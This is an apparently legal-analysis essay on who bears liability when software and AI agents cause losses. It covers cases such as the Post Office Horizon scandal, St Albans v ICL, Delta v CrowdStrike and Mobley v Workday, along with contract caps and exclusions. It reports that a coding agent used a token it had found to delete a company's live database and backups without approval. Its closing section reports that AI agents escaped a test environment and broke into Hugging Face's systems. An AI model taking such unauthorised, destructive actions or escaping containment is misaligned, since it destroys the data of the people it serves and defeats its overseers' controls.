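The Post Office scandal in Britain shows what can happen when one side controls the evidence. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran many of the branches. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon's data.

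The civil cases are closer to a software dispute. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £23,000. Castleton blamed the Horizon computer system, but he had no lawyer at the trial and could not examine Fujitsu's records. In January 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly. The order to pay the Post Office's costs, about £321,000, bankrupted Castleton.

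Proving that Horizon was unreliable took a group action by 555 claimants. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that its bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Some of the most useful evidence was in Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. The Post Office settled the case for £57.75 million.

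English law had made the subpostmasters' position worse. Until 2000, a prosecutor relying on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the Law Commission's advice, and courts went back to presuming that a machine works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Civil courts do much the same. The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts a record, but a person who can't see the error logs may have no evidence to challenge the record.

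In January 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly. It asked only about criminal cases, so this would not by itself help a company suing over an AI agent. American federal courts put more of the burden on the party relying on the computer. That party must offer evidence that the system produces accurate results, although a written certificate can be enough. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft rule that would apply the tests for expert evidence to some machine-generated evidence offered without an expert.

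A court may reasonably presume that the computer running an AI agent was working and that its log correctly records an order for 400 cases sent at 2 a.m. on Sunday. But that presumption should count for little as evidence that the distributor needed the 400 cases, because an agent can run exactly as designed and still make a bad decision.

### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* bases its account largely on posts by the company's founder, Jer Crane, who had an obvious interest in blaming his suppliers. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should do no harm, when a login problem led it to delete the live database from PocketOS's cloud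 host, Railway. The deletion also erased the backups, which were kept too close to the database to survive.

Each of the four companies could have prevented the loss or made it much smaller:

- Cursor's maker supplied the software around the model. That software let the agent use an access token it had come across and run a destructive command without asking anyone.
- Anthropic trained the model, which guessed what the command would do. Crane said PocketOS had chosen the best model available and given it explicit safety rules.
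- Railway accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation, and kept the backups where the same command could reach them.
- PocketOS left a token that could delete live data in a file the agent could read. It apparently had no complete recent copy elsewhere, since Crane described rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails.

All four therefore meet the but-for test, so it can't be used to choose between them. In an English contract claim, any supplier whose breach was an effective cause could be liable for the whole loss. A supplier that had promised only reasonable care, and also owed a duty in tort, could ask for a reduction because of the exposed token.

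When asked what had happened, the agent wrote a confession that included the sentence "I guessed instead of verifying." The confession would be weak evidence, because a language model generates such explanations after the event from the conversation and patterns in its training data, and may sound apologetic because the user is angry. A record of the command and the token the agent used would be far more reliable.

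Railway later said it had restored the data from its own disaster backups, which left PocketOS with a much smaller loss, mainly staff time and disruption for rental firms that could not find their customers' bookings. Crane wrote that the company had contacted lawyers, but no lawsuit appears to have been reported. Once the database was back, even a strong claim might not have been worth bringing. If PocketOS had no contract with Anthropic, a claim against Anthropic would also have had to overcome the economic loss rule.

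### Whether responsibility should follow control

Lawyers who draft these contracts often propose dividing risk according to who controls the decision. Mayer Brown would place more of it on the party with "the right and practical ability to make a decision". Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* applies the same idea to reports, code and other work that a vendor produces with AI. The vendor is responsible for delivering work that meets the contract, and the customer is responsible for the data it supplied and for how it uses the result. The vendor is therefore liable for a security flaw in the code it delivers, but the customer bears the risk if it modifies the code and runs it without testing it again.

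That division works because the customer can check the code before using it. At PocketOS, the agent wrote the command and ran it within seconds, so nobody could inspect it first, and there was no point at which responsibility passed from the vendor to the customer. The parties can create one by requiring approval for certain actions, but then the agent saves less work.

Control is still a useful guide to who should be responsible for each safeguard. PocketOS controlled where it kept its token, and Railway controlled whether a deletion needed confirmation. If Railway let customers create tokens that could not delete anything, PocketOS could have used one. If every token had full powers, PocketOS had less practical control than it seems, and Railway had more. But even with those facts, control alone is not enough to assign a percentage of the loss to each of the four missing safeguards.

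It works better for the distributor, because a single safeguard, a $300,000 daily limit, would have cut the loss from $6 million to $400,000. Whoever was responsible for that limit could have prevented 93% of the loss. If the statement of work told the integrator to set the limit, the integrator was responsible. If the vendor's product had no such setting, the vendor probably was. If the integrator offered a limit and the distributor refused because it would slow down purchasing, the distributor alone was responsible.

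The type of promise affects how much the distributor's other faults matter. Suppose the integrator had strictly promised that the agent would never spend more than $300,000 in a day. Under English law, the distributor could claim the full $5.6 million, before any liability cap, even though its staff had stopped reviewing orders. If the integrator had promised only reasonable care and owed the same duty in tort, a court that put 40% of the blame on the distributor would reduce the claim to $3.36 million.

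Mayer Brown acknowledges that the principle is often hard to apply, because an agent's behaviour can depend on the client's data, undocumented rules, a third party changing the model and decisions made after launch. For example, the distributor's vendor may not have chosen when the model changed if the model developer retired the old version. The vendor could still have rerun its tests and warned its clients, and it is fairer to judge the vendor on whether it did so.

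### The records a court would need

To apply any of these rules, a court has to know what the agent did and why. A&O Shearman expects evidence and causation to be central to disputes over AI, and Mayer Brown proposes giving the client a contractual right to the agent's logs, its instructions, the model versions it used and its test results. Several companies would each hold some of the important records from the distributor's weekend.

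| Record | Who probably holds it | What it would help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version behind each decision, and the date of each change | Vendor, model developer | Whether the new model was in use when the bad orders began |
| The agent's instructions, prompts and settings | Vendor, integrator | Whether anyone had set a spending limit, and who last changed it |
| The stock records as the agent saw them | Distributor | Whether duplicates explain particular orders |
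| Every call to the purchasing system, with the time and the reply | Vendor, distributor | What the agent ordered, and whether any check blocked or warned it |
| Permissions and access tokens, with the name of whoever granted them | Distributor, integrator, cloud host | Who let the agent spend that much |
| Alerts, reviews and approvals | Distributor, vendor | Whether somebody could have stopped the orders on Saturday |
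| Test results before and after each change of model | Vendor | What the vendor knew, and whether it checked |

The stock records are the easiest to lose, because the distributor's staff will want to correct the duplicates on Monday morning. Unless somebody saves a copy first, no expert can rerun the weekend's work. The experiment also needs the old model, which the developer may have withdrawn before trial. The vendor should therefore run the comparison as soon as a serious loss is discovered, preferably with the distributor's expert watching.

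The contract should state how long each company keeps its records and in what form the client gets them. Mayer Brown recommends that the client's rights continue for a reasonable period after the contract ends. A dashboard that the distributor can't open once it stops paying for its subscription would be little help in a lawsuit two years later.

Horizon and PocketOS both show why the client should keep its own copy. Fujitsu's staff could alter the data that the Post Office used against subpostmasters, and the PocketOS agent erased the backups along with the database. The distributor should keep its copy in an account that neither the vendor nor the agent can change.

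## Whether liability caps and exclusions hold

Good records may help the distributor prove a breach, but they won't raise the liability caps in its contracts. The vendor's liability is capped at $400,000 and the integrator's at $1.5 million, so the distributor can recover at most $1.9 million of its $6 million loss. It could recover much less if the contracts also exclude consequential loss and the court decides that money lost on unwanted stock counts as consequential.

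A client that can prove fraud may escape a cap, as Sky did, but most clients can't prove it. Some have instead challenged the clause itself, or argued that the supplier was careless enough to lose its protection. How much a client can recover depends on which clause it defeats, because a cap may still limit damages after an exclusion fails.

### An unreasonable cap: St Albans v ICL

In 1988 St Albans council ordered a system from ICL to run the community charge, a new local tax on each adult. Parliament was still working on the details of the tax, and both sides knew that ICL was still developing the software. A year later, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996), the system overstated the relevant population by about 3%, giving 97,384.7 instead of 94,418.7. The council thought it had more people to share its costs than it did, so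 it set the charge too low and collected £484,000 less than it should have. It also paid out a net £685,000 too much, mainly to the county council.

With interest, the loss came to £1,314,846. ICL's standard terms limited its liability to the price of the item at fault or £100,000, whichever was lower.

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act, ICL had to show that this limit was reasonable. When a limit is a fixed sum, the court must also consider the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured itself. ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance. According to the case summary *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd*, the trial judge rejected the limit because ICL had not tried to justify the figure, for example by the cost of insurance. On appeal, Lord Justice Nourse said he would probably have reached the same decision, and that an appeal court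 should overturn such a decision only if it was plainly wrong.

ICL also argued that the Act did not apply, because the council had negotiated before signing. Nourse called this reading impossible. The council had dealt on ICL's standard terms because the negotiations left them effectively untouched. A company that negotiates the price and start date of an AI agent but leaves the liability clause unchanged can therefore still rely on the Act.

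The council lost part of its award because it had recovered the missing £484,000 from local taxpayers the following year, charging them only what they should have paid in the first place. Subtracting that sum and a share of the interest leaves roughly £800,000, or eight times the cap. The same deduction could reduce the award to a client whose AI agent undercharges regular customers. If the client later bills them for the difference, it has lost little more than the interest.

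For a while the law seemed to be turning against suppliers. White (1997) reviewed the ICL appeal under the title *Caveat Vendor?*. In *Limitation Clauses, Restitution and Doomed Computer Systems*, Sarker (1999) found that another case against ICL, brought by South West Water, confirmed key parts of the appeal decision. Then the Court of Appeal upheld the supplier's clause in *Watford v Sanderson*, which SCL (2001) covered under the headline *The Rebirth of Limited Liability Clauses?*.

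The size of the cap relative to the loss does not explain why ICL's cap failed and Sanderson's survived. ICL's was about 8% of the trial award, while Sanderson's was only about 2% of what Watford claimed. The distributor's vendor has capped its liability at $400,000, just under 7% of the loss, but a judge would be more interested in how the vendor arrived at that figure. The formula, "twelve months' fees", is based on the price, not on how much the agent can spend or what insurance would cost. A vendor that had obtained insurance quotes and offered its clients a choice of caps could justify its cap much better than ICL could.

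The court also can't replace an unreasonable cap with a fairer one. It either enforces the $400,000 limit or ignores it, so the vendor could owe $400,000 or $6 million on very similar facts.

### Wasted spending: Soteria v IBM

An exclusion covers only the losses it describes. In June 2015 the insurer CISGIL, later renamed Soteria, hired IBM to supply and manage a new IT system for £175.8 million, according to HK Legal's *Court of Appeal finds that Limitation of Liability Clause does not Exclude*. IBM caused repeated delays and never delivered the system. When CISGIL refused to pay a £2.9 million invoice, IBM said it was entitled to end the contract. The trial judge decided that IBM, not CISGIL, was in serious breach. SCL's *Court of Appeal rules in Soteria v IBM* (2022) puts CISGIL's claim for money wasted on the project at £128 million.

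The contract excluded claims for "loss of profit, revenue, savings (including anticipated savings)". The trial judge thought this also covered the client's wasted spending. Her reasoning had some logic. Courts award wasted spending on the presumption that a successful project would have earned it back, so a client that claims back its spending could be claiming lost revenue or savings in another form.

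The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2022. The presumption explains why a client can recover its spending, but it does not make the two claims the same, as Radcliffe points out in *Resolving Exclusion Confusion*. Lord Justice Coulson noted that the clause never mentioned wasted expenditure, unlike the clause in an earlier case about a catering contract. He also thought a client whose supplier walks away will very likely want its money back, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Developments in contract*. A reasonable reader would expect clear words before concluding that the client had given up such an obvious claim.

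Hill Dickinson's *IT Contracts* notes that at least £80 million depended on the meaning of that clause. The High Court had awarded CISGIL a net £12 million, and the appeal raised the award to £80.5 million, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog. The award went no higher because the court enforced the contract's liability cap.

The ruling is most useful to a client that can't prove what a working system would have earned. 39 Essex Chambers' *Exclusion of claims for wasted expenditure* (2022) explains that the client may claim either its lost profits or its wasted spending, but not both. Wasted spending is much easier to prove because the client has invoices for it. But suppliers can add "wasted expenditure" to the list of excluded losses, so the ruling will mostly help clients whose suppliers use older or careless wording.

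The distributor could apply the same approach to its stock. It paid $9 million for goods and resold them for $3 million. The $6 million difference is money it spent, not profit it failed to earn, so an exclusion limited to profit, revenue and savings should not cover it.

The effect of the phrase "indirect or consequential loss" is less predictable. English courts have traditionally limited it to losses that arise from special circumstances the supplier knew about. Unwanted purchases are the most natural result of a purchasing agent's failure, so an English court would probably treat the distributor's loss as direct. American courts often treat losses from a client's dealings with other companies as consequential. The distributor bought its stock from other companies, so a New York court could treat the same $6 million loss as consequential.

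### A repair that came too late: Chatlos v. NCR

Many software contracts limit the buyer's remedy to having the supplier fix a product that doesn't work. Section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code allows this, but if the limited remedy "fails of its essential purpose", as when the supplier never fixes the product, the buyer can use the Code's ordinary remedies.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the rule in *Chatlos Systems, Inc. v. National Cash Register Corporation* (1980), the same dispute in which the trial judge had refused to recognise computer malpractice. Chatlos made equipment for the telecommunications industry and bought a computer system that NCR said would perform six functions, including payroll, order entry and stock control. Chatlos expected the system to be running by March 1975, but by then only payroll worked. When staff withdrew one part of a unit,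 the stock program deleted the whole unit.

NCR's contract limited its obligation to correcting errors that appeared within 60 days, and a separate sentence excluded consequential damages. NCR kept trying to fix the system, but a year and a half after the expected date, the system still did less than half of what it should. The judges decided the repair remedy had failed. They did not need to find that NCR had been careless or acted in bad faith, because a buyer without a working system is equally badly off either way.

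The Third Circuit upheld the exclusion of consequential damages. Courts had divided about evenly on whether such an exclusion should fail when the remedy did, and the Third Circuit treated it as a separate term, valid unless it was unconscionable. It saw nothing unconscionable in a short, clear clause between two substantial businesses. Chatlos made complex electronics and could foresee trouble with a computer, and its losses, such as wasted staff time, were the kind anyone might expect from a faulty installation. Chatlos therefore lost the $63,558.16 that the trial judge had awarded for such losses.

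Chatlos could still recover the difference between the value of the system NCR had promised and the value of the one it delivered, which was more than the award it had lost. Quimbee's *Chatlos Systems, Inc. v. National Cash Register Corp* gives the system's price as $46,020 and describes expert evidence of what the promised system would have been worth. The trial judge used that evidence to award $201,826.50, more than four times the price, and the Third Circuit upheld the award in 1982. A client whose contract promises that a cheap agent will do the work of several buyers might seek similar damages, which would grow with the value of what was promised.

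The failed-remedy argument is otherwise weak when an agent causes a sudden loss. NCR never managed to repair its system, but the distributor's vendor could restore the old model on Monday morning. The distributor would have a working agent within days, which is all a repair remedy is meant to provide, but it would still have lost $6 million. ICL's standard terms went further and excluded any loss from a defect that ICL had fixed at its own expense within a reasonable time.

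The vendor may also argue that section 2-719 doesn't apply because it governs sales of goods and the client bought a subscription. Some American courts apply the Code to software by analogy, but a client can't count on a court doing so.

### Gross negligence: Delta v. CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update to its Falcon software that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, as Stempel reported for Reuters. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and said it lost over $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any liability in the "single-digit-millions", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. That would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

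Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in Georgia on nine counts, two of which were requests for lawyers' fees and punitive damages. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's request to dismiss the case. News reports differ on who won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says Delta could pursue "much of" its lawsuit, and AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* says it could pursue the majority of its claims. Transportation Today's headline, however, was *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

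The individual claims are easier to follow than the headlines:

- Ellerbe let Delta pursue gross negligence and computer trespass.
- She rejected the fraud claim as far as it concerned statements made before the two companies signed their contract on 30 June 2022. A narrower fraud claim, about an alleged back door into Delta's computers, survived.
- Delta had already withdrawn its claims for product liability and for breach of Georgia's consumer protection law.

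Delta kept its best chance of getting past the cap, but lost or gave up several other claims.

In Georgia, gross negligence means failing to take even slight care, and a contract generally can't protect a party from liability for it. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. Judge Ellerbe considered that enough to state a claim of gross negligence, and noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". She assumed that Delta's allegations were true and did not decide whether the liability cap would apply.

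The economic loss rule was the main obstacle, because Delta had a contract with CrowdStrike and was suing in tort. Delta argued that applying the rule would go against both companies' intentions. Ellerbe was not persuaded. In passages quoted by Transportation Today, she called both "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have clearly agreed to avoid the rule, and said Delta's interpretation would "eviscerate" it.

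The judge accepted the rule but still let two tort claims continue, because Georgia courts make an exception when the defendant has broken a duty that exists independently of the contract. The trespass claim is the clearer example. Delta alleged that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had no permission to install this one. The law forbids entering someone else's computer without permission, whether or not the parties have a contract. The claim that CrowdStrike tested its product badly looks much more like a complaint about the contract, and CrowdStrike will probably keep making that argument.

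CrowdStrike has blamed Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated systems and refusal of help. In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike told investors that the two sides were still exchanging evidence, so nobody yet knows whether the facts amount to gross negligence or how much Delta could win in damages if they do.

The allegation about a single computer would be hard to repeat against the vendor of an AI agent. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the new model buys far too much in 90 out of 1,000 runs on the distributor's records. A single test has a 9% chance of revealing the problem. Thirty tests have a 94% chance of showing at least one bad weekend, but the old model, which fails in 20 out of 1,000 runs, would also show one 45% of the time. The vendor might need a couple of hundred runs to be confident that the new model was worse. A vendor that ran no tests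 looks a lot like CrowdStrike in Delta's complaint, but one that ran thirty and misread the results was probably just negligent, and its cap would hold.

The trespass claim doesn't fit most AI agents well either. CrowdStrike's update ran on Delta's own machines, whereas most agent vendors change a model on computers that they or their suppliers control. A distributor that had refused automatic model changes could sue for breach of contract, but would struggle to show that anyone had entered its computers.

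Whether a cap holds also depends on where the client sues. New York courts won't enforce a cap that would leave a grossly negligent party owing only a nominal sum, but they treat conduct as grossly negligent only if it is close to reckless. English law has no general exception for gross negligence, so unless the contract includes one, an English client has to argue that the cap was unreasonable. Many negotiated contracts do exempt gross negligence from the cap. A client with such a clause can sue for breach of contract, and so may avoid having to argue about the economic loss rule.

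### The terms on which vendors sell agents

The usual terms for AI agents are similar to ICL's. This table compares what ICL told St Albans council in its tender and standard conditions with the usual terms for AI products, as Reworked and Bristows describe them.

| Subject | ICL in the 1980s | AI vendors now |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | The item's price or £100,000, whichever was lower | Usually the previous twelve months' fees |
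| Excluded losses | Indirect or consequential loss, and loss of business or profits | Consequential loss |
| Quality of results | The council had to satisfy itself that the programs were fit for its purpose | No warranty that outputs are accurate |
| The client's part | No claim for loss that the council could have avoided by following ICL's reasonable advice | The client supplies accurate data and has a person review what the agent does |

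Modern vendors can promise little, even for software whose failure can halt an airline's operations. CrowdStrike says it typically warrants that its cloud services will meet general industry standards and materially match its online help pages. It says its indemnities generally cover claims that its products infringe others' intellectual property.

In *Suisse Atlantique* (1966), a dispute over a chartered ship, Lord Wilberforce reasoned that the parties can't have intended an exclusion so broad that it deprived one side's promises of all legal force and reduced the contract to a "mere declaration of intent". English courts use this principle to choose between possible readings of a clause, not to override a clear one. It is little threat to a cap, since the promises of a vendor that may have to pay $400,000 still have legal force. It is a bigger problem for a vendor that disclaims the accuracy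 of everything its agent does and also excludes every loss that inaccuracy could cause.

ICL made a similar argument. It said that because the council knew the software was still in development, the council had impliedly agreed to take it "bugs and all" unless ICL was negligent. The Court of Appeal rejected this because accepting unfinished software does not give the supplier permission to deliver software that can't do the job expected of it at that stage. By the same reasoning, a client warned that an agent "may make mistakes" should expect an occasional wrong order, but hardly an agent that can't do purchasing.

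Sir Iain Glidewell, another of the judges, added that a contract to supply a program normally includes an unwritten promise that the program will be reasonably capable of doing what both sides intend. The court did not need this point to decide the case, and a supplier can exclude the promise with clear words. But Glidewell based the promise on general contract law, so it could help a client even if an AI agent does not count as goods.

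Clauses that require human review are harder to judge. Suppose a vendor sells a distributor an agent advertised for "autonomous purchasing", but its terms require the distributor to check every order before relying on it. The agent places 5,000 orders a month. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 167 hours, roughly a full-time buyer's monthly hours. If the court reads the clause literally, the distributor has bought a product it can't use as advertised.

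A judge might avoid this by reading "review" as sensible supervision, such as checking large or unusual orders. A judge might also apply the Unfair Contract Terms Act, which stops a supplier from relying on a standard term to deliver something substantially different from what the client reasonably expected, unless the term is reasonable.

But sensible supervision might have prevented the distributor's loss. If the $9 million came from 40 very large orders, a buyer could have checked them all in 80 minutes, at two minutes each. A clause that required approval only for orders above $50,000 would let the agent do nearly all of its work without review, and would be easy to defend as reasonable. The distributor would lose a dispute over such a clause because its staff had stopped reviewing anything.

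### What the distributor could recover

Suppose the distributor's agent was worth $250,000 less than the one it was promised, and that this shortfall is a direct loss under any definition. The table shows the most the distributor could recover if it proves that both companies broke their contracts. For simplicity, the table treats the $6 million as the whole loss whenever the stock counts toward it.

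| What the court decides | Most the distributor recovers |
|---|---|
| Both caps apply, and the stock is a direct loss | $1.9 million |
| Both caps apply, and the contracts exclude the stock as consequential loss | $250,000 |
| The exclusion does not cover the stock, as with the wasted spending in *Soteria* | $1.9 million |
| A repair-only remedy failed, but the exclusion stands, as in *Chatlos* | $250,000 |
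| The vendor's cap and exclusion are unreasonable, as in *St Albans* | $6 million |
| The vendor was grossly negligent, and the law or contract then lifts its cap and exclusion | $6 million |

Reading the exclusion narrowly is worth up to $1.65 million to the distributor, but only if the exclusion would otherwise have covered the stock. In the table, the *Chatlos* argument leads to the same figure as a valid exclusion, but it helps a client whose contract offered only a repair, because that client would otherwise get no money.

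The distributor recovers more than $1.9 million only in the last two rows, where it defeats the vendor's protection. It doesn't also need to defeat the integrator's cap, because a company whose breach was an effective cause of the loss may owe all of it. The distributor's own carelessness could still reduce the award if the vendor broke only a duty of care.

These two arguments also depend on different evidence. To show that the cap was unreasonable, the distributor needs emails from before it signed, which might show that it asked for a higher cap and the vendor refused to discuss one. To show gross negligence, it needs the vendor's test records from just before the model change. A distributor that never read the liability clause may have no such emails and may struggle to explain why.

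### Higher caps for autonomous acts

A client could avoid much of this by negotiating a separate, higher cap on liability for actions the agent takes without anyone's approval. The argument for a higher cap is that an agent's fee has little to do with the damage it can cause. The distributor, for example, paid about $33,000 a month for software that could spend $9 million in two days.

A low cap also gives the vendor less reason to prevent losses. In the earlier example, 500 clients each have a 1% chance a year of the same bad weekend, and together they lose an average of $30 million a year. With caps of $400,000, the vendor pays at most $2 million of that, which is probably still enough to make a built-in spending limit worthwhile.

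A liability cap can discourage vendors from taking more expensive precautions. Suppose that retesting the agent on each client's records before every model change costs $10,000 per client a year and halves the risk. The tests would be worth doing because they would save each client an average of $30,000 a year. But with a $400,000 cap, they would save the vendor only $2,000 a year per client in damages, so the vendor would run them only if it cared about its reputation or could charge extra for them. The savings in damages alone would cover the vendor's testing costs only if the cap were at least $2 million, five times the annual fee.

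A vendor in England might also raise its cap for fear that a judge will reject the low one, but that fear may not be enough to justify the increase. Even if a $2 million cap were certain to hold, raising the cap from $400,000 would make sense only if the vendor saw more than a 29% chance of a court ignoring the lower cap and awarding the full $6 million.

There are also serious arguments against higher caps. With a $2 million cap, the vendor's expected damages per client rise from $4,000 to $20,000 a year if it takes no new precautions, and it will want to pass that increase on to every client, including those that had already limited their agents. A faulty update that hit all 500 clients at once could cost the vendor $1 billion instead of $200 million. If the vendor doesn't have $1 billion, clients couldn't collect the full damages allowed under the higher cap. The vendor could add an overall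 limit for all clients, but then each client's protection would depend on how many others had losses at the same time.

The parties would also argue about which acts were autonomous. If a buyer clicks "approve all" on a list of 200 orders without reading them, a person has approved the orders only formally. The simplest definition of an autonomous act is probably any action for which the log shows no approval by a named person. But this would give vendors a reason to add approval buttons everywhere, and staff who see hundreds of them a day will soon stop reading what they approve.

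For agents that only spend money, the parties may do better to negotiate permissions than caps, since a daily spending limit can keep the loss within the existing cap. A higher cap is more valuable where no setting can limit the worst possible loss, for instance where an agent edits customer records or negotiates by email. Large clients can get one. In CISGIL's contract, IBM's cap covered more than 60% of the spending that CISGIL claimed to have wasted, but CISGIL was buying a £175.8 million system and had far more bargaining power than a distributor paying $400,000 a year.

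## Claims by outsiders and passing the loss back up the chain

The distributor agreed to its vendor's $400,000 cap, but the shops it supplies and its job applicants did not. A contract generally binds only those who make it, so an outsider harmed by an AI agent can claim its full loss from any company that owes it a legal duty. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets two companies give an outsider rights under their contract, but they can't use the contract to take away rights the outsider already has.

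The obvious company to sue is the client that used the software. Jake Moffatt, for example, sued Air Canada over its chatbot. But the client may have no money, or hundreds of clients may have used the same software on the same person. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through one vendor's software, so he sued the vendor.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that companies using Workday's screening tools turned him down every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination.

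Workday argued that the federal discrimination laws did not cover a software vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue. The laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Judge Rita Lin held that a company can become such an agent when employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The legal agent is Workday, not its software, so the ruling fits the usual view that a computer program is only an instrument.

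Lin's reasoning depends on how much the software decides. Mobley had alleged that it recommended some candidates and rejected others, instead of applying each employer's criteria "in a rote way". The rejections in the middle of the night made this plausible. Lin refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because Mobley had not alleged that it found candidates for employers.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, when the employers using it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. In that case, nobody would be liable unless the vendor was. Clients of AI agents could easily be in the same position as those employers.

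Mobley's remaining federal claims are for disparate impact, which means a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's employment law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be liable under that law for its own part in the hiring, whether or not its customers are. Employers are still at risk too, and Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the federal employment regulator expects them to check the tools they buy for bias.

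No court has decided whether the software discriminates. Workday says it considers only job qualifications. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those people. It also says applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

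That comparison is weak evidence, because most job applicants are rejected or hear nothing wherever they apply. Comparing how often employers rejected older and younger applicants with the features on and off would be more useful, but Workday says the data the applicants obtained from it contains no ages. The applicants can't see Workday's own bias tests either. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that legal privilege protects the test data, because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. A client can ask for a vendor's test results before signing a contract, but an outsider has to ask a court afterwards, and a vendor that tests its product through its lawyers may be able to refuse.

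Lin will hear Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. If applicants have to sue individually, few will find it worthwhile, so Workday may pay little even if the law favors the applicants.

The ruling also depends on the words "any agent" in the discrimination laws. A shop that loses money because the distributor's AI agent sent it a false delivery date can't rely on those words.

### The passengers' claims against CrowdStrike

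The faulty CrowdStrike update that led to Delta's lawsuit also stranded travellers. Eight passengers sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance, mainly to recover costs such as hotels, replacement flights and missed work. According to their complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, the update delayed up to 46,000 flights on the first day, and airlines cancelled more than 5,100.

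The passengers lost in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stops states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and courts apply it to negligence claims as well as regulations. In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas rejected the passengers' objection that CrowdStrike is a cybersecurity company with customers in many industries, because the claims were about delays, rebooking and baggage, and the passengers themselves had said the airlines relied heavily on the software. The judge also thought that vendors facing such claims would charge airlines more.

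On 20 May 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026). The whole decision is the word "AFFIRMED" and a reference to a court rule. It is unpublished and gives no reasons, so it offers other courts little guidance.

Suing the airline instead would not have helped much, since a federal judge in Georgia had already used the same law to stop similar claims against Delta. *CrowdStrike Stranded Passengers*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, complains that a protection already too generous to airlines now covers a software company. The complaint seems fair, since passengers can't recover their hotel costs from CrowdStrike even though Delta can still try to recover its own losses.

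The 1978 Act applies only to air carriers, but a similar federal law covers trucking and could matter if a trucking company's AI agent mismanages deliveries. In other industries, an outsider would have a different problem, because American courts seldom let strangers sue for purely financial loss caused by carelessness.

California makes some exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), its Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a contractor for business it lost because the contractor's work on the heating and air conditioning was late, although the contractor's only contract was with the restaurant's landlord. The work was meant to benefit the restaurant, and the harm was easy to foresee. But in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away. It worried that it would have no sensible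 way to limit who could sue.

A shop suing the distributor's vendor would argue that its position was like the restaurant's. That argument would be reasonable if the vendor had set up an agent specifically to take orders from a few named shops. If the vendor sold a general purchasing agent and had never heard of the shop, the gas leak case would be the closer comparison.

### The suits over Hugging Face

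In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two lawsuits followed, neither brought by Hugging Face.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco at the end of September. It accuses the company of breaking California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission or causing such access. LASST argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

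LASST may have to show that it has a right to sue. The computer crime law lets the owner of a computer or data sue over the owner's losses, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's. LASST must also show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

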